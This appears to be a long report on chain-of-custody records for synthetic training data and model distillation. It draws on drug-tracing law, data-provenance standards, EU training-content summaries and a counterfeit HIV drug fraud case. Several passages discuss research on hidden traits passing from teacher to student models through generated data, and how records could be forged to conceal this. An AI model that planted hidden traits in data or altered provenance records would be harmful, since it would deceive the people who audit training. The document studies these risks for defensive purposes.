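When the vendor delivers B's 800,000 examples in eight shards, the company recomputes the hashes and compares them with the vendor's list. Unlike US drug tracing, the transfer record should cover possession as well as ownership, so that it includes contractors who handle data they never own. It should also note whether the sender kept a copy. If the company later deletes 5,000 outdated answers from shard 3, it will have a new shard with a new hash, and a transfer record has to link it to the old one.

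Merging loses the most information. The company combines T's 12 shards with B's eight, for a total of 2,000,000 examples, and shuffles them so that training doesn't cover all of T's answers before B's. It saves the result as 20 new files, each with examples from both teachers. Suppose it then sends a contractor 200,000 examples from the mixture. If the transfer record lists only the inputs and outputs of the merge, anywhere from none to all of the contractor's examples could be from T. If it also states that the company drew the subset at random, the number from T is almost certainly within 1,000 of 120,000, because 60% of the mixture came from T. Even then, nobody can tell which examples came from T. The company could have avoided this by labelling each example with its original shard before shuffling.

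The training entry for S1 lists the shards S1 trained on, which may be fewer than those available if training stopped early. It also gives the starting checkpoint, the number of passes through the data, the system prompt during training and the hash of the finished model. Finally, it records the training method, including the learning rate, the rank if the company used LoRA, and whether S1 trained on the teachers' probabilities or only on their text. In experiments by Feng and colleagues and by Dubiński and colleagues, such choices affected whether a trait or skill passed to the student.

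### How fine should the record be?

A company could keep these records for each example, shard, run or dataset. For the data that trained S1, the choice looks like this:

| Level | Number of entries | What the company can no longer tell |
|---|---|---|
| Example | 2,000,000 | Nothing about origin, provided the label stays attached |
| Shard | 20 before the merge | Which examples within a shard share a particular history |
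| Run | 2, if B's examples came from a single run | Which part of a run a problem affected |
| Dataset | 1 | Which teacher generated which examples |

The older software that ran for three hours on 8 March produced about an eighth of shard 7, or 12,500 kept examples, since T produced one shard a day. With a label on each example, the company could remove just those. With shard records it would have to remove all 100,000 examples in the shard, and with a run record all 1,200,000 in the run. If it had recorded only the merged dataset, it could not separate T's examples from B's and would have to discard all 2,000,000.

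Drug companies number bottles rather than tablets because nobody wants to print a number on every tablet. Labelling every training example is much easier, but the label is just text in the file, and an engineer who converts the file to a simpler format may drop it. The best default seems to be a record for each shard, with no shard containing output from more than one run, and labels on individual examples whenever someone mixes shards. If a company shuffles all its shards into 20 new files, records of those files alone are hardly better than one record for the whole dataset.

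Coarse and fine records can also work together. Li and colleagues first mapped which whole datasets had fed into others, then used the map to decide where to look for exact matches between individual examples. The matches showed that 46.48% of the content in the open-instruct-v1 dataset was redundant, because the same source had entered by more than one path.

### How S2 descends from T

Linked together, the records form a directed graph. Each model, run and shard is a point, and an arrow leads from each source to whatever came from it. For the models alone, let $P(x)$ be the direct sources of model $x$, meaning its base model and any teachers. In the example,

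$$P(T)=\{M\},\quad P(B)=\{N\},\quad P(S1)=\{M,T,B\},\quad P(S2)=\{M,S1\}$$

The ancestors of a model are its direct sources, their direct sources, and so on back to the beginning:

$$A(x)=P(x)\cup\bigcup_{y\in P(x)}A(y)$$

For S2, this gives $A(S2)=\{M,N,B,T,S1\}$. T is an ancestor of S2, but S2's training entry and the generation record for its data don't name T and lead only to S1. To find T, an investigator has to open S1's training entry, follow its shards back through the merge, and read the generation records for those shards.

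If the company deletes S1's records when it retires the model, no record will connect S2 to T. Similarly, a US drug pedigree could omit everyone before the last authorized distributor. The connection between T and S2 may well matter, because they share a base model, and Vo and colleagues saw a trait persist through a chain of students with the same base model as the teacher.

Each point in the graph has to be a checkpoint. Suppose a vendor trains version 2 of a product on version 1's answers and sells both under one name. A graph of product names would then show the product as its own ancestor. Giving each checkpoint its own point removes the loop, because a checkpoint can't learn from data that a later one generated.

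Li and colleagues built a graph of this kind for public data. They started with 83 widely used datasets and had language models read the documentation, research papers and code repositories to identify each dataset's sources. People reviewed the uncertain cases. The graph grew to 430 datasets and 971 connections. Mathematics datasets had the longest histories, with an average depth of 2.92, compared with 1.05 for general-purpose ones.

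But every point in that graph is a dataset, so the teachers don't appear in it. The graph would connect S2's training data to the source of its questions, but not to the data that trained S1. A graph without models therefore lacks the link that distillation adds. The method also depends on what dataset builders choose to write down, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can't recover a source that a builder omitted or concealed.

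### What existing formats can express

Since 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has recommended a format called PROV for describing where data came from. Its three basic elements are entities (things, such as a shard), activities (things that happened, such as a generation run) and agents (people, organizations or programs that bear some responsibility). Standard relationships connect them. For example, a shard "was generated by" a run and "was derived from" another shard. PROV can represent the whole graph from T to S2, but it was designed for any kind of data and has no standard field for a temperature or a system prompt.

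Croissant version 1.1, which MLCommons published in January 2026, recommends PROV for provenance. A builder can attach a history to a dataset, a file, a column or a single value. These cover every level in the table above except the run, which a builder can record as a PROV activity. One example in the specification lists the program that generated the labels, "SyntheticDataGenerator-v1.2", as an agent. If a builder copies this pattern for T without also listing T as an entity that the run used, the graph may stop at a name and version number, with no link to the data T trained on.

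MLCommons (2026) says that the new version of Croissant "enables chain-of-custody checks and audits" and that 700,000 datasets carry Croissant metadata. But the specification doesn't require provenance, so a dataset can carry this metadata without any record of its history. Croissant describes datasets, so the training entries for S1 and S2 would have to go somewhere else.

They could go in SPDX, a Linux Foundation format that began as a way to list the components of software and now has separate profiles for AI systems and datasets. Several of its standard relationships fit the example directly. T "generates" a shard, S1 is "trainedOn" it, S1 is a "descendantOf" M, and a shard can be "copiedTo" another place. SPDX has no standard relationship for distillation, so a reader can infer it only if the record states both that one model generated the data and that another trained on it.

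SPDX also has a profile for software builds, with fields for the configuration, parameters, environment, and start and end times. These fields could describe a generation run, although calling one a "build" would be unusual. SPDX's *Dataset* page requires a declared licence and a concluded licence for each dataset, but the Linux Foundation guide marks the Dataset profile's fields for data collection and preprocessing as optional.

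SPDX 3.0.1 is the version in general use. SPDX (2026) released a candidate for version 3.1 in January for testing and warned that some features might change. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the new version updates the AI and Dataset profiles and increases relationship types from 59 to 76. The project's *News & Announcements* (2026) listed no final release as of mid-October, and a tool the project announced that month produced files for 3.0.1. A developer starting now would be wise to use 3.0.1.

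CycloneDX, a competing bill-of-materials format, can list T and S1 as "machine-learning-model" components and the shards as "data" components. *Minimum Elements*, a developer's proposal for checking bills of materials automatically, puts a dataset's identity, creation and provenance under the "data" component. These components are enough to inventory models and datasets, but a generation record needs far more detail.

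The closest thing to an official list of fields comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, in which cybersecurity agencies from the seven countries worked with the European Commission. The group published its voluntary minimum elements in May 2026. They include a hash for each model and dataset, and a description of each model's lineage, with "models used for distillation" as an example, so S1's entry should name T and B. For a synthetic dataset, however, the group suggests recording only "the methods used to create it", which a vendor could do by writing "generated by a language model". S2's entry would name S1, and a reader would find T only by obtaining S1's entry as well.

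A company could build most of a custody record today by describing its shards in Croissant and its models in SPDX, and linking them by their hashes. It would have to invent its own fields for rejected examples, unexplained losses and sampling settings. Two companies that did this could both follow the standards and still be unable to read each other's records automatically. Agreeing on perhaps a dozen field names would help more than another general format.

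### Where data differ from drug packages

A thief who copies a shard, unlike one who takes a bottle, leaves nothing missing, and the copy has the same hash as the original. The count of 10,000 unaccounted-for examples might therefore reveal a crashed server, but it would never reveal a copy. The European check at the pharmacy counter doesn't transfer to data either. Each pack should reach a patient only once, so a second appearance of its number is suspicious, but a company can properly train ten models on the same shard.

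Perfect copying also has advantages. A laboratory destroys the tablets it tests, so it has to judge the batch from a sample, but a data buyer can check every byte of a shard without using any of it up. The company can also keep an exact copy of everything T generated, including the rejected examples, and examine it years later with better tools.

Rewriting is harder to deal with. Suppose a contractor has another model paraphrase T's 1,200,000 answers. Every hash changes, and a search for matching text may find little. Li and colleagues also note that comparing datasets by content becomes unreliable once someone has rewritten or expanded the examples. The earlier model's influence may still survive, since *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* found traits passing through paraphrases. A drug repackager must keep records linking the new identifier to the old one, and a similar rule would work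 here. The contractor should record the paraphrasing as a new generation run, with its own checkpoint and settings, and list T's shards as the prompt source. Without this record, it may be impossible to reconstruct the link from the text.

Unlike rewriting, training leaves no separate pieces to identify. As Hohensinner and colleagues point out, a model's parameters don't link back to its training data by default. Ingredients mixed into a tablet are also hard to separate, but a chemist can often measure how much of each is present. No comparable test of S1's weights can measure how much came from T. The 60% in the training entry is only T's share of the examples. T's influence on S1 could be much larger or smaller, depending on what the examples contained and how the company trained on them. The training entry can establish that T's data was used, but not how much it affected S1.

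Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because there may be no finished shard to label. A model answers a set of prompts, a grader scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then answers more prompts. Suppose a run makes 1,000 such adjustments and uses 4,096 answers for each. It will produce about four million examples from 1,000 successive versions of the model, so a record could not name a single version as the source of the data. The company may also save few of the answers and almost none of the model versions.

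One solution is to close a shard at regular intervals. Croissant has a similar rule for "live" datasets, which keep changing after publication. In MLCommons' example of stock prices, a file for a past year gets a hash, but the current year's file doesn't get one until the year ends. A reinforcement-learning run could save its answers after every 50 adjustments, hash the file, and keep the checkpoint from the start of that interval. This would narrow the source of each answer to one of 50 consecutive versions of the model.

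If storing the answers is impractical, the company can record the starting checkpoint, the prompts, the software, the random seeds and the grader. This is closer to a recipe than to a batch record, because it describes how the data should have been produced but keeps no data to check against that description. The grader is the most important item because the student generated all the answers itself. A record of which model generated the text would list only the student, and would not show the source of any trait that came from the grader.

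## What do AI developers record and disclose today?

Outsiders can judge a developer's records mainly by what it publishes, and until recently few developers published much about the models behind their synthetic data. The European Union's AI Act now requires any company that places a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. (A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots.) The company must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), and Section 2.5 of the form covers synthetic data.

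### What Section 2.5 requires

The company first states whether it created synthetic data to train the model, or had someone else create it. If so, it ticks the types of data, such as text or images, names the general-purpose models on the market that generated the data, and links to those models' own summaries where they exist. For any other models, including its own unreleased ones, it must provide "information", which should include a general description of what those models trained on, if the company knows. This applies only as far as copyright holders and others with a legal interest need the description, or as far as it is needed to stop the company from using the model to get round the rest of the form.

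The section covers distillation and AI feedback, in which one model's judgements of another model's answers guide training. A judge like the one in Kim and Choi's experiment should therefore appear there, even if it wrote none of the training text.

The links between summaries are the most useful feature for tracing. In the earlier example, T taught S1 and S1 taught S2. If the company had released all three models with summaries, a reader could follow the links from S2's summary to S1's and then to T's. If it had kept T for internal use, the reader could get no further than a general description of T's training data.

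The Commission's stated reason for covering distillation is competition, since companies may want to know how others have used their models. It wasn't trying to detect inherited traits, and the form would be poorly suited to that.

### What the form leaves out

Companies don't have to report models that they used to "clean or enrich" data, for example by writing descriptions of images. A company could therefore leave out a model that rejects bad answers, since it arguably just cleans the data, although a custody record would list it among the filters. While the Commission was drafting the form, rights holders and campaign groups wanted companies to disclose both the generating model and the "data-cleaning standards" for synthetic data, according to slides from the AI Office (2025), the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Section 2.5 of the form includes only the model.

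The form is also unclear about how to classify rewriting. A developer that has a model rephrase a billion web pages could report this as either training on the model's outputs or enriching a dataset. The ambiguity matters because a model's traits can pass through its paraphrases.

Public datasets are a bigger gap. A company that trains on a synthetic dataset that anyone can download reports it in Section 2.1, with all other public datasets, and has to name it only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. For a company that trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is

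$$0.03 \times 10{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 300{,}000{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

A million teacher answers of 1,000 tokens each come to a billion tokens, or 0.01% of the total. The company could cover them with a general statement that some of its public data is synthetic. Distillation datasets are usually tiny by pretraining standards, so a size threshold will miss most of them. Yet Cloud and colleagues needed only 10,000 short number sequences to pass a preference for owls from a teacher model to a student. Even when a company must name a public dataset, the form doesn't require it to name the model that generated the data.

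Purchased data can go undisclosed in a similar way. In the earlier example, the company got 800,000 answers from a vendor whose teacher was B. If it commissioned them, they belong in Section 2.5, and the company should name or describe B. If it bought the same answers as a dataset the vendor already had in stock, they belong with other private datasets in Section 2.2.2, where the company must name the dataset only if it is publicly known and never has to mention B.

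Even a complete answer to Section 2.5 is only a list of models. The form has no field for which dataset each model generated, how much of it, when, or with what prompt. A company could list ten generators when one of them wrote 90% of the data, and a reader couldn't tell which. The Commission left out the exact mix of sources to protect trade secrets. It requires a versioned name for the model the summary covers but only a "name" for each generator, so the list may not identify the exact checkpoint used.

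### How four companies answered

Four summaries from the summer of 2026 give a fair idea of the range. They are OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and the one NVIDIA published in August for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models. All four companies said they had used synthetic data.

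| Company and model | Marketed models named as generators | Answer about other models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | "Including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4" | Specialized internal and third-party models, unnamed |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | The "Gemini 3 family" | It "may use" fine-tuned internal models and models that aren't general-purpose |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | None; it lists types, such as large language models | Some data came from unreleased Anthropic models |
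| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Dozens, grouped by maker and often with a version | 11 internal teachers, all named, with a general account of their training |

OpenAI's answer names real products, but the word "including" leaves room for others. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) had named GPT-5.4 as a generator, so a reader can trace GPT-6 Astra to GPT-5.5 and then to GPT-5.4. A year before, the public could not have learned this much about a model's ancestry from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 is harder to trace because the name covers several models. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the lab could find none for Sol or Terra. OpenAI also gave the same answer, word for word, about internal and third-party models in its summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6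 Astra. Perhaps its practice hadn't changed, but a reader can't tell whether the same internal model helped to train both products.

Google's summary covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, which includes Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It lists the Gemini 3 family as the source of the synthetic data, so the disclosure is circular. Presumably earlier members of the family generated data for later ones. Separate entries for each checkpoint would remove the circularity.

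Anthropic didn't name any model in the field for model names. Synthetic data can also appear outside Section 2.5 of the summary. Under user data, Anthropic reports that it may train on data from its employees' use of "internal-only model versions". Conversations with a model normally include the model's replies, and the form doesn't require a company to identify the model when it reports those conversations as user data.

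NVIDIA disclosed far more than the other three. Its list ranges from small models by Alibaba and Microsoft to Google's Gemini 3, and often gives the exact release. But a single summary covers Nemotron models released between December 2025 and August 2026, so readers can't tell which teachers trained which model. The names of the 11 internal teachers all begin "NVIDIA-Nemotron-3-Ultra-Teacher", which suggests that they share a base model with Nemotron 3 Ultra. NVIDIA doesn't name the teachers' base model. Knowing it would help because hidden traits pass most readily between models with the same base.

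The split between Sections 2.1 and 2.5 can also hide whether a developer trained on another model's output. NVIDIA's list of public datasets includes WildChat-1M, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The only OpenAI models it lists as generators are gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download and which didn't write ChatGPT's replies in that dataset. NVIDIA may have kept only the users' questions and had other models answer them, so that no text by ChatGPT reached Nemotron. But it could also have trained on ChatGPT's replies and still have filled in the form correctly.

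### How researchers graded the summaries

As of January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found no public summaries of training content from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller organizations, and a Microsoft document for the model Phi-4 that followed a similar structure but may not have been meant as a summary. The first two authors work at Trinity College Dublin and the third at Mozilla, which funded the study.

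They graded these five documents on 242 points, 28 of which concerned synthetic data and other sources. They gave each point full, half or no marks, weighted by importance. They used these marks to calculate scores for transparency (whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people could find, understand and act on it).

On synthetic and other data, three of the five documents scored 100% for transparency, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B scored 60%, and Phi-4 scored 9%. A document could score 100% while disclosing little, because a company that answers "no" to the question about synthetic data has nothing more to fill in, and the researchers didn't penalize blanks. SmolLM3-3B lost marks partly because Hugging Face had put the names of marketed models in the field for unmarketed ones. It scored 0% for usefulness on this part, although a reader could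 still find the names.

The researchers had no access to training data or internal records and couldn't check whether the answers were true, so the scores measure how well a company filled in the form. One researcher scored each document and a second went through the scores with the first, so their complete agreement is weak evidence that the scoring is reliable.

The number of summaries has grown quickly since then. By 7 August, the group had found 39, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It mostly gave them a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The researchers complained of ambiguous wording, including on synthetic data, for which the form has explicit fields. The group's website now lists 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and another 46 models that appear to need one. The rise partly reflects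 a longer search, since some of the new finds cover older Microsoft models. But in August, MiniMax was the only Chinese company the group knew had a summary, and the list now also includes Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

NVIDIA's Nemotron summary has a B for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ and a D+, Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) scores Anthropic's answers on synthetic and other data at 31% for completeness and 100% for correctness. The correctness score is presumably high because the answers are so general that they could hardly be wrong, so a company seeking a high score would have little reason to be specific.

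### Enforcement in the EU and California

The duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

Companies are supposed to publish the summary by the day they release the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but the first version of its summary is dated 29 July. Google's first summary for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 2 July 2026, more than seven months after the release. OpenAI completed the summary for GPT-6 Astra the day before the model's release in September. The prospect of fines seems to have helped, though Claude Opus 5 came out before enforcement began and Anthropic's summary for it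 is dated the day of release.

The AI Office may check whether a company has filled in the form correctly and require corrections. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August. AI Accountability Lab, citing the news outlet Euractiv, reports that the office is investigating compliance with the rules on summaries. The European Commission ruled out work-by-work assessments and checks for specific content, so the office won't check whether a company used a particular work.

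These requests could matter more than the summaries. The AI Act also requires most companies to keep technical documentation on where their training data came from and how they cleaned and filtered it, and the Office can request this documentation. US drug tracing also relies on records that officials can request, but US law lists what each record must contain. The AI Act has no comparable list for a generation run, so if an official asks which checkpoint produced a dataset, the company might not have recorded it.

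California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires much less disclosure about generators. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must post a high-level summary of their training datasets, covering a dozen points such as the datasets' sources or owners, their size, and whether the developer cleaned or modified them. A developer has to disclose only whether it used synthetic data. It may explain why, but it doesn't have to name the model that generated the data. The AI company xAI sued to block the law, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued. Almost every large developer would now answer "yes" about synthetic data, so an investigator learns very little from the answer.

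### Naming a generator for each dataset

Some developers of open models go well beyond what either law requires. NVIDIA (2026) released Nemotron 3 Super in March with a model card, a page of documentation for users, that covers 153 training datasets. For most of the synthetic datasets that NVIDIA made itself, a table gives the size, the seed data (the material that the prompts drew on) and the generator. For example, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 generated a dataset on economics, of about 73 million tokens, and another on formal logic. The last four digits identify the July 2025 version. If somebody found a fault in that version, an investigator could start with those two datasets and leave most of the others alone, which isn't possible with any of the four EU summaries.

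The table doesn't show how much each of two models contributed to a 1.6-billion-token set of multiple-choice questions. The entry for a scientific coding dataset names Qwen3-235B-A22B but links to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a later version with different weights. The link may be a mistake, but without a hash, readers can't tell which checkpoint was used. The table also omits prompts, sampling settings and counts of rejected examples, though outsiders can inspect most of the data because NVIDIA has released it.

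NVIDIA lists the generator of four datasets from other companies as "Unknown", much as the G7 group recommends for missing hashes. Large developers rarely show the limits of their own records this way. Most published summaries don't distinguish what a company won't disclose from what it doesn't know.

The card also includes details missing from NVIDIA's EU summary of the same model. It lists Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, an older NVIDIA model, as the generator of a mathematics dataset, and Gemini 3 and GPT-5 as sources of prompts for a third party's search dataset. The EU summary's list of generators includes Gemini 3 but not GPT-5 or Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. NVIDIA may have had a reason for leaving them out, but someone who read only the EU summary wouldn't know they were missing.

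NVIDIA also reports on the card that some teachers occasionally wrote reasoning that favoured "specific political entities" or promoted nationalistic narratives. It removed those examples with filters that search for particular words and patterns. Such filters can catch open propaganda, but not a signal like the one in Cloud and colleagues' number sequences. The strong form of that effect seems unlikely here if the teachers were outside models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, which have different base models from Nemotron. But NVIDIA doesn't name those teachers, so readers can't use its table to find the datasets they generated.

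### Reconstructing a history from documentation

Few open datasets come with a table like NVIDIA's, so Li and colleagues had to build their graph of 430 datasets and 971 links from whatever documentation the dataset builders had written. Their software starts from a dataset's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models and datasets. Language models read the documentation and must separate true sources from datasets mentioned only for comparison, giving evidence for each link. The software then matches informal names to exact datasets, discards any link in which the supposed source is newer than the dataset built from it, and repeats the process for every source it finds.

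The graph revealed problems that a single builder could not easily have seen. Of the 83 datasets the researchers started with, 17 contained more than 1% redundant examples because the same source had been added more than once. Fast-Math-R1-SFT, for example, combines OpenR1-Math-220k with a larger dataset that already contained it. The researchers also found benchmark questions in 19 datasets, including questions from tests of mathematics, coding, science and truthfulness.

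Caco-1.3M, which inherited 37.95% of Omni-MATH without directly including it, shows why this kind of contamination is hard to notice. Omni-MATH has 4,428 problems, so the inherited share is about

$$0.3795 \times 4{,}428 \approx 1{,}680$$

problems. If each appears once among the dataset's 1.3 million examples, they make up about one example in 770. Somebody who read 100 examples at random would probably see none of them. A model that trained on the dataset would nevertheless have seen more than a third of the test. Its developer could also truthfully report that it had never added Omni-MATH to its training data, and would probably believe that the model's score was clean.

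These checks can remove false links, but they can't supply a source that the builder never mentioned. Li and colleagues have no complete set of true histories to compare their graph with, so nobody knows how many links are missing. Of the 285 general-purpose datasets in the graph, 68% are end points, where the software found no earlier source or stopped because the dataset dates from before 2020. Some of these builders may have started from scratch, and others may have copied from several places without recording it, but the two cases look the same in the graph.

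Documentation can also name the model that generated a dataset but not the examples that model trained on. NVIDIA made a mathematics dataset called Nemotron-PrismMath using problems from OpenR1-Math-220k and another collection, and one of its generators was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. That model's name is unusually informative because it shows both the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and the student, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the teacher's outputs. A reader can therefore trace Nemotron 3 Super back through the dataset and the student to DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek released the student's weights without its training examples, so only DeepSeek could show which examples passed from the teacher to the student, and only if it kept them.

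## Can the records be forged or altered?

A record can go wrong in three ways. Someone can change a true entry later. For example, an engineer might edit the record of how synthetic data was generated after a problem comes to light. Someone can also make a false entry at the start, as a vendor might by claiming that a cheap open model wrote its answers when a competitor's model did. Or someone can leave an entry out, as a contractor might after paraphrasing a shard. Software can detect later edits quite reliably. It is much worse at detecting false and missing entries, and a recent medicines fraud consisted mostly of these.

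Between April 2020 and September 2021, the owners of Safe Chain Solutions, a drug wholesaler in Maryland, paid over $92.8 million for more than 28,000 bottles of black-market HIV medicine and resold them, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida, in *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*. False ownership documents made the drugs look legitimate. Two of the owners, the brothers Patrick and Charles Boyd, went to trial, so many of the company's emails and chat messages are now public.

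### How Safe Chain got its papers

The Boyds bought drugs from at least five black-market suppliers, who had obtained them from patients. Peter Khaim, the owner of the supplier Boulevard 9229, testified that he bought bottles on the street, removed the prescription labels and shipped them in cardboard boxes. Safe Chain bought more than $35 million of drugs from Boulevard and more than $42 million from another supplier, Gentek, according to *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Florida.

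At the time, US law still required sellers to pass on a drug's sales history along with the transaction information and statement, which the trade together calls a T3. Boulevard hadn't supplied one, so Safe Chain sent it a blank form. Adam Brosius, the third owner, called the form "super simple to fill out" in an August 2020 email that prosecutors filed in 2025 as *Exhibit 128*. The legal declaration was already printed at the bottom, so anyone who filled in the boxes also promised, among other things, that the company had not knowingly provided false information.

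The next day, Charles Boyd explained to Boulevard that the chain should run from the manufacturer to an authorized distributor, a wholesaler and then a pharmacy. His emails, which prosecutors filed in 2025 as *Exhibit 132*, show him trying to find out who had supplied each lot after Safe Chain had ordered it. Boulevard's representative sent the addresses of two pharmacies and asked for payment of overdue invoices before providing the rest. Boyd replied, correctly, that the law required a T3 with every shipment, but Safe Chain kept buying.

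On 28 September, Safe Chain received 551 items from Boulevard with a T3 for only one product. The company's director of compliance, Abbie Divilio, tried to verify the T3 and learned from a neighbouring business that one pharmacy listed on it had moved out three or four months earlier. She asked Boulevard's consultant, who used the name King Kimchi, how anyone could have bought drugs from that pharmacy within the past month. King Kimchi answered that they always bought from places that wanted to get out of business, according to emails that prosecutors filed in 2025 as *Exhibit 177*.

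A T3 that appears to be the same one looks plausible. It lists four sales of five bottles of the HIV drug Biktarvy: from the manufacturer, Gilead Sciences, to Rochester Drug Co-Op in September 2018, from Rochester to the pharmacy that October, from the pharmacy to Boulevard in September 2020, and from Boulevard to Safe Chain two weeks later. Safe Chain asked Gilead to confirm the first sale, and four days later Gilead replied that the document didn't match its records.

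Gilead explained in a letter that it had not judged any actual medicine. It had seen only a document and didn't know whether Safe Chain held the bottles. A false pedigree is evidence that somebody lied about a drug's history, but it doesn't show what is in the bottle. Safe Chain's lawyer, Martha Rumore, forwarded the letter to a colleague, and prosecutors filed it in 2025 as *Exhibit 209*.

Another forgery included a false contact for verifying the sale. In March 2021 a new supplier, Synergy Group Wholesalers, provided pedigrees that named DMS Pharmaceutical Group as an earlier seller and listed a contact there. Dakota Flowers, a compliance specialist at Safe Chain, noticed that the contact had a Gmail address and a phone number from a different area code, so she wrote to DMS at its company address instead. DMS replied that it had not sold the drugs, had no relationship with Synergy and no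 longer employed the person named. Patrick Boyd forwarded this to Brosius as a "possible problem", in an email that prosecutors filed in 2025 as *Exhibit 243*. If Flowers had used the contact details on the pedigree, she might well have received a false confirmation.

### What Gilead's records showed

Pharmacies had begun complaining to Safe Chain by August 2020. At least a dozen times, they reported bottles that contained the wrong drug. One patient unwittingly took Seroquel, an antipsychotic, and lost consciousness for 24 hours.

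Gilead compared the pedigrees of eight bottles with its own sales and manufacturing records. Susmitha Sunkara, a Gilead quality director, concluded in a statement for the company's lawsuit against Safe Chain that all eight pedigrees were false (*Declaration of Susmitha Sunkara*, 2021).

| Pedigrees | First sale on the document | What Gilead found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | To Drogueria Betances, an authorized distributor | Gilead never sold it those lots, and Betances had never supplied Gentek, the next company listed |
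| 2 | To companies that weren't authorized distributors | Gilead had never sold them Biktarvy |
| 2 | To an authorized distributor in August or September 2019 | One lot didn't exist until December 2019, and the other didn't ship until January 2020 |
| 1 | To an authorized distributor in January 2021 | Gilead had sold the whole lot by August 2020 |

Gilead examined these eight bottles because someone had complained about them, so they can't show what share of Safe Chain's papers was false. But in each case Gilead could disprove the pedigree from its own records. One document left the date of Gilead's supposed sale blank, which Safe Chain could have noticed without asking anyone.

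Some of the most useful entries were missing. A pharmacist told Gilead that his pharmacy had reported a bottle of Seroquel tablets to Safe Chain in October 2020 and heard nothing back. Gilead had no record of the complaint until February 2021. A former compliance manager at Safe Chain testified that the Boyds told her not to put her concerns in writing. They also failed to report many incidents to the FDA.

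In December 2020 Gilead was still trying to learn who had supplied one counterfeit lot. In a chat that prosecutors filed in 2025 as *Exhibit 484*, apparently about Gilead's request, Charles Boyd told Divilio that he didn't want to provide the T3. He suggested answering that Safe Chain had confidentiality agreements with its vendors and had bought from an authorized company. An honest AI developer could give much the same answer, so an auditor couldn't easily use it to tell honest developers from dishonest ones.

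A jury convicted the Boyds in October 2025 of conspiracy, wire fraud and introducing misbranded drugs. In March 2026 a judge sentenced Charles to 20 years in prison and Patrick to 18. Brosius had pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit wire fraud and received 97 months. The case is under appeal, according to *USA v Adam Brosius, Patrick Boyd and Charles Boyd*, an overview by the Partnership for Safe Medicines, which campaigns against counterfeit drugs.

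News reports sometimes give a much larger number of bottles, which comes from Gilead's civil suit against 140 companies and individuals. Gilead alleged that these defendants sold 85,247 counterfeit bottles worth more than $250 million, according to the Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Fake HIV medication has made its way to U.S. pharmacies—and patients*. The criminal jury didn't consider that figure. Safe Chain settled with Gilead for $2.7 million in 2024.

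### Would serial numbers have stopped it?

In 2020, US manufacturers already had to put a serial number on each bottle, but a T3 only had to include the lot number. A T3 for five bottles from one lot could therefore accompany any five bottles from that lot. Today's documents must list each bottle's serial number, which would have made it harder to reuse a T3 for other bottles. But Boulevard could have copied the numbers from the bottles in its boxes.

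Checking with the manufacturer might not have helped either. Gilead's *Second Amended Complaint* (2021) alleges that counterfeiters opened genuine bottles, put in other tablets and resealed them. If the label was still intact, the serial number was valid, because it identifies the bottle rather than the tablets inside. Gilead could have caught the fraud by also checking which distributor had bought that bottle, but US law doesn't require a pharmacy to ask the manufacturer before an ordinary sale.

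Five of Sunkara's eight bottles lacked the two-dimensional code that genuine bottles had on the base. The declaration doesn't state whether this code contained the legally required serial number, so it is unclear whether scanning those bottles would have worked.

Deactivating serial numbers at dispensing, as European pharmacies do, would probably have caught more of the counterfeits. Many of them came from suppliers who had bought medicine back from patients, according to Gilead (2022). If the first pharmacy had deactivated the number, a scan at the second would have raised an alert, whatever the bottle now contained. Deactivation wouldn't help with bottles stolen before any pharmacy had dispensed them.

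If someone replaced the data in a shard, the shard would no longer match its content hash. But a dataset's name or web address has the same weakness as a serial number, since the dataset's owner can put different files behind it.

### Detecting a changed shard

Suppose the company in the earlier example keeps generation records for teacher T's shards 5 to 8. In June an engineer learns that some answers in shard 7 recommend an illegal tax scheme, and that the company has already trained a model on them. To hide this, he replaces 40 answers in the stored file.

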